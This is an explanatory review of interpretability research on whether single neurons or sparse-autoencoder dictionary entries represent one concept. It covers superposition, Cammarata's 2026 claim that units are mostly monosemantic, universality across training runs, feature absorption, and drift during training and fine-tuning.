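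Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Text may already have the structure that the autoencoder looks for, since each word is rare and only a few topics are present at a time. Let the input vector be $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of mostly zero features and $D$ maps them into fewer dimensions. A random layer that multiplies by a matrix $W$ produces $WDz$, a different mixture of the same few active features, and an autoencoder can still pick them out. Alternatively, random networks may add this structure. In experiments with artificial data and with word vectors, the outputs of a small random network were easier to describe with a few active entries than its inputs were. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more in a full model.

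They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models, and one measure did show a difference. They calculated how widely each entry's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H=-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $i$. $H$ is zero for an entry that responds only to "papers" and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, it rose from the early layers to the later ones, while in the random models it stayed low. A wide spread isn't enough by itself, because the entries from the version with noise had the widest spread of all, and their descriptions were useless. Only the trained models had entries that responded to many different words and still had descriptions that predicted where they would be active.

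## Does one neuron stand for one thing?

Like many researchers since 2023, Heap and colleagues named the entries of a learned dictionary instead of the units themselves. Researchers do this because hidden units often seem to respond to several unrelated things, so any single name would be wrong much of the time. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped establish that view argued that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence.

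### The cat and car unit

The best-known example of a neuron that stands for more than one thing comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied it unit by unit, and their 2020 article *Zoom In* reports clear meanings for many units, such as curves and dog heads. But they described unit 4e:55, number 55 in a late layer called 4e, as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", a description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's 2023 introduction to the subject, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*.

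A unit that responds to several apparently unrelated things is polysemantic. Suppose such a unit is active for 600 photographs of cats and 400 of cars. The name "cat" has a precision of 60%. "Cat or car" is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the two go together or what else might activate the unit. The ambiguity also affects the next layer, because this unit's activation alone doesn't distinguish a cat from a car.

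An older result had already raised doubts about naming single units. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues looked for the images that gave the highest values of

$$\langle \phi(x),e_i\rangle\qquad\text{and}\qquad\langle \phi(x),v\rangle$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations for image $x$, $e_i$ picks out unit $i$, and $v$ is a random direction, which mixes all the units. The top images for a unit had something in common, such as white flowers. But so did the top images for a random direction, such as dogs with brown heads. Szegedy and colleagues could see no difference in kind between the two, and concluded that the meaning lay in the layer as a whole.

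They judged the images by eye. Bolukbasi and colleagues later got the same result for BERT with people who didn't know which examples came from units. However, BERT's unit 221 is in a list of running totals, and the network applies no threshold or curve to these. In most hidden layers, the network applies such a function to each unit separately, which gives units a role that other directions lack. Bau and colleagues found signs of this in an image network. When they mixed a layer's units by a random rotation, which preserves all the information, they could name far fewer of the resulting directions with Network Dissection than of the original units.

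### Three features in two units

Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic units. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, either with one unit or as a direction across many units. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions.

The smallest useful case has three features and two units. The directions for the features are 120 degrees apart:

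| Feature | Weight on unit 1 | Weight on unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Flower | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither Unit 1 nor Unit 2 has a simple name, because each responds to more than one feature. Unit 1 responds to all three, since a cat raises its activation and a car or flower lowers it. Unit 2 responds to cars and flowers in opposite ways.

The next layer can still recover the features. For each feature, it multiplies each unit's activation by the feature's weight for that unit, adds the results and replaces any negative total with 0. If the image shows only a car, the activations are −0.5 and 0.87. The total for "car" is 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1. The totals for "cat" and "flower" are both −0.5, which become 0, so the layer correctly recovers only "car".

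The method goes wrong when features appear together. An image with a cat and a car gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87, from which the next layer recovers each feature at half its proper strength. If all three features are present, they cancel out, and the activations are the same as for an image with none of them. But if each feature appears independently in 1% of images, only about 0.03% of images contain more than one, so a network can store an extra feature with few errors. If each appeared in half of the images, half of all images would contain more than one, and the arrangement would be nearly useless.

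The three directions can be rotated together by any angle without changing the angles between them, so the next layer can recover the features equally well. For example, rotating them by 30 degrees gives the weights (0.87, 0.5) for cats, (−0.87, 0.5) for cars and (0, −1) for flowers. Unit 2 now has an activation of 0.5 for a cat and 0.5 for a car. Anyone studying it would find a cat and car unit, but cats and cars share it only because of the angle that training happened to reach. If superposition explains unit 4e:55, there is no point in looking for what cats and cars have in common.

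### Naming dictionary entries instead

If features are directions, the obvious step is to find the directions and name those. Sparse autoencoders, the second networks that Heap and colleagues used, are meant to do this. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations $x$ and computes a longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero, then rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d z+b_d$$

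ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of $W_d$ is one dictionary entry, a direction across the units, and the matching number in $z$ is that entry's activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce

$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The second penalises large and numerous entries in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Designers usually fix each column of $W_d$ at length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking $z$ and enlarging the columns.

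Because of the penalty, the entries tend to match features. In the first arrangement above, a car gives the activations (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with an entry in the car direction can rebuild them with that entry alone, at a strength of 1, for a penalty of $\lambda$. A dictionary with entries along the axes of the two units needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of $1.37\lambda$. People can then name the "car" entry as they would a unit.

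*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1, the network that contains unit 4e:55. It reports that the autoencoders split some polysemantic units into cleaner features and revealed curve detectors that the earlier study of single units had missed.

The penalty makes dictionary entries too weak. With $\lambda=0.2$, the loss is lowest when the "car" entry has a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. The penalty can also merge features. A cat and a car together give (0.5, 0.87), which has length 1. Rebuilding this from the two separate entries adds a penalty of $2\lambda$, but an extra entry pointing in that direction adds only $\lambda$. If cats and cars often appeared together, a dictionary with room for another entry would have a lower loss with one for the pair. An entry may therefore stand for two things, just as a unit may.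 Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can also end up with different entries.

### Cammarata's second look

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on units too early. He says superposition was the wrong explanation for the famous examples, including those he had helped to publish. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, presents the essay as informal research and a working hypothesis.

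One of them is unit 4e:55. In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in his newsletter, thezvi, Cammarata describes returning to a grid of cat and car images he had seen hundreds of times and asking what one thing they might all show. He thought it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a point.

Unlike "cat or car", this name predicts responses to things nobody had included in the original description, so testing those things can show that it is wrong. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the unit also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames, and reports that round shapes lower the unit's activation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque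 after all*, a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not activate it.

These are good signs, but "V shape" is an incomplete name for the unit. A revision of the essay on 30 October made clear that the unit still detects cats and cars, as Head Topics reports, and that they share the V shape. If a unit responds far more to a cat's face than to a plain V drawn on paper, its name should mention cats.

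Cammarata's general explanation is recursive generalisation, in which a unit begins by detecting one thing and adds related things as training continues. He describes a language-model unit that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might call "iy" and "do it yourself" an arbitrary pair, because they wouldn't see the "diy" step that connects them.

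He also gives examples where the form of the text hid the connection. One unit in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led him to "pr".

Cammarata blames the vision network's design for much of the difficulty in interpreting its units. People could interpret almost none of the units in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. He trained new versions of the same size on the same data, with later improvements to the architecture, and judged 99–100% of the units in that layer to be easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader units, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate units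 for particular cars. Under superposition, one would expect the smaller networks to combine unrelated things instead.

Cammarata also challenges a circuit from *Zoom In* that seemed to show superposition. A car detector passed its signal to a set of dog units, and the researchers assumed that later units would recover the car from that combination. He reports that no later unit does so, and he knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

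### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's most quoted figures come from language models. The table compares them with a result from OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata started and in which GPT-4 described units in GPT-2 XL.

| Year | Network | What had to be true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | A description predicts the activation on each token | 1.7% of units |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | The unit has one main meaning | about 70% of 500 sampled units |
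| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job | roughly 90% of poles |

The 1.7% figure came from the project's most generous measure and was well above the share of units whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. Cammarata estimates that about another 7% of poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, have two related functions. He estimates that he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2–4% of poles. He calls these audits preliminary.

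The first two rows describe the same network, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools or a different standard, and the standard did change. Suppose we test a unit on eight tokens, four from a passage about the *Titanic* and four from a recipe. Its activation is 8 on the word "sank" in the first passage and 0 on every other token. A model given only the description "the Titanic" might predict 8 for all four *Titanic* tokens and 0 for the recipe. The correlation with the actual activations is only 0.38, which fails the 2023 test, yet everyone might agree that the unit has one main meaning. Mowshowitz makes this point in thezvi, writing that nobody has shown a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

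With 500 units, chance alone would move the 70% by about four percentage points either way. A different judgement of what counts as one meaning could move it much further.

The change from units to poles matters too. In many recent language models, a hidden unit computes the product of two quantities:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

The vectors $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ are two sets of incoming weights, and SiLU is a curve that stays near zero for negative inputs and rises for positive ones. If $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is 3, SiLU gives 2.86. The activation is then 5.7 if $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is 2, and −5.7 if $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is −2. A pole is one sign of a unit's activation, so a unit like this has a positive and a negative pole, which push the rest of the network in opposite directions.

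A unit that was strongly positive for Colorado and strongly negative for socks would count as two poles with one job each. Giving each pole its own name is reasonable, since the network can distinguish positive from negative. But if 90% of poles have one main job, that doesn't mean 90% of units stand for one thing. Between 80% and 90% of units would have one main job on each pole, and those two jobs may be unrelated.

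### How loose is "one meaning"?

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and said several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

Each step in the history of the "iy" unit is reasonable, since "diy" contains "iy" and is short for "do it yourself". But a chain of reasonable steps can connect almost anything. If every related offshoot counts as part of one meaning, a patient enough observer will find very few units with more than one meaning. The essay describes another unit as tracking the sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than an expensive one. That description may be exactly right, but it has many parts that someone could adjust to fit the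 examples.

Cammarata accepts some of this. He writes that the proportion of units with one job depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one regards as a single thing. A unit for the *Titanic*, for instance, also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. He also thinks the exact percentage matters less than why things share a unit. If they share it because they are similar, studying them can reveal what they have in common.

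That is a fair answer for understanding how networks learn, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to use the unit as a symbol. A program that searches for people doing home repairs by checking the "do it yourself" unit will also pick up words that contain "iy", even if the unit came to respond to both naturally.

Hindustan Times reports that Nanda is also concerned that people who understand part of what a unit does can't easily guarantee that they have found everything it does. A unit for pointed objects might contribute to something harmful only when another unit is also active, and people couldn't tell this from either unit's name.

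Goodfire also has an interest in the outcome. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership. On the other hand, Cammarata is arguing against his own papers. Neither fact settles whether he is right, but both are reasons to want results from people outside the company.

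### What units do to the rest of the network

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), appeared on 10 November and uses a more exact standard. Tigges, Kowal and three colleagues, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of units, called experts. They traced which earlier units make a given unit active and which later units use the result, rather than only checking whether the unit's top examples look alike. They then grouped cases with similar connections into "modes".

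Most units had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One unit for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The connection might be that "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", though many pairs of words share an ending. Tigges and colleagues say that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

They also tested how much the weak activations matter by keeping only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts for each token and setting the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2, this increase would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6% on average. Names that fit only strong activations therefore cover most, but not all, of what the units do in this model.

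Descriptions written by AI agents did well in further tests. A second model used them to distinguish passages that activated a unit from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom mentions Colorado or any other state. In a harder test, replacing a unit's strong activations with values predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the unit off. This result links the description to the unit's effect, whereas in the test by Huang and colleagues, descriptions were little better than chance at finding units that affected the answer.

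*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many units each model needed for a token if loss could rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more units, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's figure left out an expert that is always on. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active units.

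These results show that a unit with one clear meaning may explain little by itself, though they don't show that units have several meanings. If a single prediction depends on 286,000 units, someone who has named every one correctly must still find out what they do together. The group also found that units in two other mixture-of-experts models looked selective partly because the router had already grouped similar tokens. It has not yet checked this in Goodfire's model.

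In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what units add to the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a language model adds to. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the Gospel writer. Someone who named the unit after its effect would find one word, even though its inputs cover two unrelated subjects. An automatic description of its inputs didn't mention John.

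Shone and Dunlap found that a unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence from outside Goodfire that supports Cammarata, but it isn't comparable to his 90% because they counted cases instead of units or poles. A unit can also pass their test even if the inputs that activate it have nothing in common except the word that should follow. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units, although those units mostly represent related concepts. So a unit may stand for roughly one thing even when no single unit stands for the fact.

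A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce a layer's output from the layer's input instead of rebuilding the activations it is given. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many of a transcoder's entries closely match single units in the layer, because they have almost the same incoming and outgoing directions as one unit and are active at the same times. The layer's strongest units explain most of its computation and are about as easy to interpret as the transcoder's entries.

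But the remaining entries include many concepts that no single unit represents. This is some evidence that features are spread across units, as superposition would predict, but it is weak because these entries change when researchers train the transcoder from different random weights, and they don't match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Some may be useful summaries that the transcoder created rather than features the network itself uses.

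### Results that would decide between the accounts

Superposition and recursive generalisation can both produce a unit that responds to cats and cars. They differ in why the two share a unit, and so in what should happen under other conditions:

| Test | If superposition is the cause | If recursive generalisation is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a unit through training | Unrelated responses appear without a link | New responses grow out of earlier ones |
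| Train again from other random weights | Different things share units | Similar things share units again |
| Give the network fewer units | Units combine more unrelated things | Units cover broader categories |
| Check what later units use | They recover features from combinations of units | They mostly use each unit's shared meaning |

Cammarata has reported evidence for the right-hand column in the first, third and fourth tests, mainly from vision networks and from examples that he chose. Running the same tests on a random sample of units in several language models would give much stronger evidence. Finding several clear circuits in which later units recover an unrelated feature from a combination of earlier units would strongly support superposition. Both accounts may be right, but about different features. A network could give common features their own units and store rare ones in superposition,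 and an audit of each unit's strongest activations would mostly miss the rare ones.

These tests work only with a stricter way to judge what is related. An experimenter could, for example, include decoys by mixing the strongest examples from two randomly chosen units, presenting them as if they came from one, and asking the same judges whether they have one main meaning. Random directions should go through the same procedure, and Tigges and colleagues include baselines of that kind.

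Suppose the judges correctly accept every unit with one meaning, but also accept a fraction $f$ of the mixtures. If they accept 90% of real units, the true share with one meaning is

$$s=\frac{0.9-f}{1-f}$$

If the judges accept 5% of the mixtures, the true share is 89%, close to the original figure, but if they accept 80%, it is only 50%. inneratom-ai has announced that it will label units to test the 90% claim. Including decoys would show how much its result depends on how lenient the judges are.

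## Do the same symbols reappear in another network or after more training?

People who have named the units of one network may want to reuse the names for a second network of the same design, or for the same network after more training. An output unit's name carries over to a second network without extra work. If "dog" is second on the list of categories, the second output unit gets a target of 1 for every photograph labeled "dog", whatever random weights the network starts from. Two networks may still disagree about some photographs of wolves, but the name belongs to the same unit in both.

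Training targets don't assign a meaning to each hidden unit, and the units in a hidden layer can be in any order, so unit 17 may respond to curves in one network and to fur in the next. If only the order differs, one can find the curve unit elsewhere in the layer. But the second network may have no curve unit, either because it doesn't represent curves or because it represents them across many units.

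### Rotating the hidden causes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that hidden causes are not identifiable without further assumptions. This means that more than one set of causes fits the data, however much data there is.

Imagine a program that draws pictures of balls from two numbers, $z_1$ for size and $z_2$ for brightness. It picks each number independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The density of a pair of numbers is

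$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$$

which depends only on the pair's distance from the centre. Rotating all the pairs therefore leaves the distribution unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees (with one axis flipped) gives two new numbers,

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

and these are also independent and standard normal. A second program could pick $u_1$ and $u_2$, work out the size as $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$ and the brightness as $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$, and draw exactly the same pictures equally often. In this program, raising $u_1$ makes a ball bigger and brighter, and raising $u_2$ makes it bigger and darker. A network that sees only the pictures has no evidence that "size" and "brightness" are better categories than "big and bright" and "big and dark".

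The argument is easy to see with normal distributions, but the theorem covers any two or more independent causes that have a density. These causes can always be mixed in infinitely many ways so that each new cause depends on all the old ones and the data stay the same. The proof stretches each cause into a normal distribution, rotates the result, and undoes the stretching.

Labels are the most direct way to remove the ambiguity. If people label some pictures with the ball's size, $u_1$ and $u_2$ do not match the labels. Another way is to compare related pictures, such as pairs in which only the size changes.

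A third way is to assume that the causes are not normally distributed and that each pixel is a weighted sum of them. If size and brightness each take every value from −1 to 1 equally often, the pairs fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which $u_2$ must be near 0 whenever $u_1$ is near its maximum. Since $u_1$ and $u_2$ are not independent, a program that looks for independent causes can reject them. This method recovers the causes except for their order and scale, but pixels in real photographs are rarely weighted sums of anything people would name, and the theorem applies again if the relationship can be curved.

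Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the assumptions built into six existing methods were enough in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images whose true causes they knew, using six settings for each method and 50 random starts for each setting. The settings and random starts mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

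The argument doesn't apply directly to most hidden layers, where single units have a role that rotated directions lack. It also doesn't show that networks will learn different categories. Training might produce the same ones every time for reasons unrelated to the data, so testing this requires training several networks and comparing them.

### Matching units between networks

To compare two networks, researchers run the same inputs through both and calculate the correlation between each unit in one and each unit in the other. Correlation ignores scale, so a unit that is always three times as active as another counts as identical to it. The researchers then need a rule for deciding which units belong together. Here are some invented correlations for two layers of three units:

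| | Unit P | Unit Q | Unit R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Unit B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Unit C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If each unit in the first network is matched with the unit it correlates with most in the second, A and B both match P, C matches Q, and the average correlation is 0.80. If each unit in the second network can be used only once, the best arrangement is A with P, B with R and C with Q, and the average falls to 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, all three units recur under the first rule but only two under the second. The first rule is better for checking whether the second network has anything like unit B, and the second for checking whether the two layers have the same list of categories.

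Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, applied both rules to four image networks that they had trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. In the first layer, some units had a partner with a correlation near 1, while for others the best partner's correlation was about 0.3. Both rules gave the same partner for most units. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match, perhaps because one network had six units covering the variety of human faces and the other had five.

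Matches were closest in the first and fifth layers and weakest in the fourth. Li and colleagues also found that small groups of units in different networks could cover the same range of patterns but divide it up differently. This resembles the example of the balls, where two pairs of numbers contain the same information but need different names.

A language model has so many units that one of them will match fairly well by luck. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore compared each unit's best match with its best match in a randomly rotated version of the other network's layers. For unit $i$, the excess correlation is

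$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

where $M$ is the set of other networks, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real unit and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a rotated one. They counted a unit as universal if its excess was above 0.5.

One study compared five versions of GPT-2 medium, each trained from different random starting weights, by running them on the same 100 million tokens. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 units in one version (about 1.3%) were universal, meaning that the other versions had units that were active on much the same inputs. In the smaller GPT-2 small, the share was 4.16%. The universal units usually had clear meanings. One was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active in medical texts.

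The other 96–99% of units were not necessarily unique to one network. A unit with an average best correlation of 0.8 would fail the test if rotated units reached 0.4. The share of units that pass also depends heavily on the threshold. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar rule to versions of GPT-2 small late in training, and 11.3% of units passed with a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6.

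### Two dictionaries for one network

Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the network's own features, so their entries might seem more likely to recur. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on the activations of one network, using the same data in the same order and changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights.

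Each entry has two directions, one that determines when it is active and one that it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched the entries one to one, once by each direction. They counted an entry as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Only 30% of entries were shared for a layer of Llama 3 8B with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M with about 33,000 entries. Letting several entries have the same partner gave essentially the same share in this experiment.

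Adding more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched entries only slowly. With nine dictionaries for the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these entries were hard to describe, but not all. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The entry paired with it in a second dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10, so someone who had trained only that second dictionary might never have known that the network represented these names.

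### Splitting and absorption

The size of the dictionary also affects which categories appear. One entry in a small dictionary may split into several in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate entries for tokens starting with "L" and with "l" in a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B. This kind of splitting is fairly harmless, because people can recognise the two entries and combine them.

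Larger dictionaries divide categories more finely, but they also capture information that smaller ones miss. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some entries improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others made it worse, because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information.

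Some of the overlapping entries combined several entries from the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues explain this using an example with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six entries can represent a blue square with "blue" and "square", while a dictionary of nine can have a separate entry for "blue square". As with cats and cars that often appear together, one combined entry incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate ones, so the penalty favours nine combinations over six simpler categories, even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

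To take such combinations apart, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the entries of the first. An entry for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They concluded that larger dictionaries are unlikely to produce a single correct vocabulary, and recommended choosing a size that suits the task. They left open whether another method could find one.

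Absorption, in which a specific entry replaces a general one for some tokens, is harder to notice than splitting. Chanin and colleagues studied an entry in Gemma 2 2B that appeared to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It was active for most tokens that start with "S" but not for "short". A separate entry for "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that part, the "short" entry no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

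The cause is the same as with the blue square. The word "short" always starts with "S", so using one entry for both facts incurs a smaller penalty than using two. The researchers reproduced the effect with four artificial features. A general feature was present in 25% of inputs, and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. After training, the general entry was active only when the specific feature was absent, so it was active for 20 of every 25 inputs where it should have been. This gives a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.8. When all the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly.

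Absorption appeared in every language-model dictionary the researchers tested, and more often in larger and sparser ones. Making the dictionary less sparse tended to lower precision instead. Absorption matters for anyone who uses an entry as an alarm. If an entry for "deception" had lost one kind of lie to a more specific entry, the alarm would not go off for that kind of lie, even though the entry's strongest examples would all still show deception.

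### The case for consistent dictionaries

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have accepted inconsistency too readily. They measure the agreement between two dictionaries $A$ and $B$ of $n$ entries as

$$\mathrm{MCC}(A,B)=\frac1n\max_{\text{matchings}}\sum_{(i,j)}\frac{|\langle \mathbf{a}_i,\mathbf{b}_j\rangle|}{\lVert\mathbf{a}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}_j\rVert}$$

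which is the average similarity after the best one-to-one matching. Autoencoders of a type called TopK, which keep the $k$ strongest entries for each input and set the rest to zero, reached about 0.80 on Pythia 160M.

They also give a theoretical reason for hope, since sparsity is the kind of extra assumption that Locatello's theorem requires. If at most $k$ entries are active at once, different sets of active entries never produce the same activations, and the data are varied enough, then only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scale of its entries. In a test with 16 artificial features, up to three of which were active at a time, TopK autoencoders scored 0.97 at recovering the true features, compared with 0.63 for standard autoencoders.

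The theorem's guarantee assumes $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ suitable examples for a dictionary of $d$ entries. With $d=16$ and $k=3$, that is 3 × 560² = 940,800 examples, far more than the 50,000 in the test. The good result shows that autoencoders can do well without the guarantee, but nobody could collect enough examples to meet the condition for a dictionary of 16,384 entries.

The 0.80 figure is an average similarity, so it doesn't mean that 80% of entries recur. Paulo and Belrose instead counted entries above a threshold. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the most consistent results for each type of autoencoder. Unlike them, Paulo and Belrose found TopK less consistent than the older type. The two groups used different layers, dictionary sizes and amounts of training, any of which could explain the difference.

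Agreement was much higher for common features than for rare ones. Features that were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, while the most common had 0.96. A name for a rare but dangerous behaviour is therefore among the least likely to recur. When features matched closely, their automatic descriptions usually matched too. A language model rated how similar the descriptions were from 1 to 10, and the closest pairs of features averaged 8.3, while the most distant averaged 1.7.

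Names can be reused when the same symbols reappear, but they can still be wrong. The penalty that favours absorption is the same in every run, so two dictionaries could both wrongly exclude "short" from "starts with S". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting stability across random starts while treating any dictionary as one valid approximation among several.

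### Units that change during training

A network's units can change what they respond to while its performance stays the same. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) calls lasting changes of this kind representational drift, which neuroscientists first described in brains.

*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) tracked the "carriers" of particular constructs in computer code, meaning the 5% of units that respond most to each construct. The model's error on the constructs reached its lowest level within the first 4% of training, but the carriers kept changing throughout training. The model also came to depend more on whichever units were carriers at the time, so a list of names from early in training would have become less accurate as the carriers became more important.

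A unit or dictionary entry may also keep part of its old meaning as it acquires a broader one. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that features in language models began as detectors for particular tokens and later came to represent abstract groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. The change continued after accuracy levelled off. The finding concerns dictionary entries, but it fits Cammarata's account of the unit that began with "iy".

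Other evidence points to more stability. Nandan and colleagues found that over 80% of the units that were universal at one stage of training were still universal at a later one, and over 90% in the last two layers. But universal units made up only about 5% of all units and were probably the most stable. Staying universal also doesn't show that a unit kept its meaning. A unit that switched from commas to full stops would still count as universal if the other networks had a comma unit at the first stage and a full-stop unit at the second.

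The method for following an entry through training can also hide changes. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a new dictionary at each stage and links two entries if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.5. Small changes add up along a chain of these links. If an entry has a correlation of 0.5 with its successor, and that successor has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, the correlation between the first and third can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. An unbroken chain is therefore weak evidence that the first entry's name still fits the last entry.

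### Checking names after fine-tuning

*Flash Interpretability* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished network to follow instructions. It named each hidden unit after the token the unit favoured most, and this top token stayed the same for 75.4% of units. One of these was a "dog" unit. When the researchers set its activation to a high value in the tuned model, the model always gave dogs as its favourite animal.

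Most names of this kind stayed the same, but about a quarter changed. If ten named units each had an independent 75.4% chance of keeping their top token, the chance that all ten would keep it would be 6%. Some of the changes may be trivial, such as from "dog" to "Dog". But a unit can also keep its top token while the inputs that activate it change.

Comparing a whole layer's activations before and after fine-tuning can miss such changes. Two activation vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.96 look almost identical, but if both have length 1, the second has a component of length $\sqrt{1-0.96^2}=0.28$ perpendicular to the first. That can be enough to switch a dictionary entry on or off. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) ran activations from a fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B through the dictionary made for the original model and found that fine-tuning disrupted some named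 entries even though the activations as a whole stayed closely aligned.

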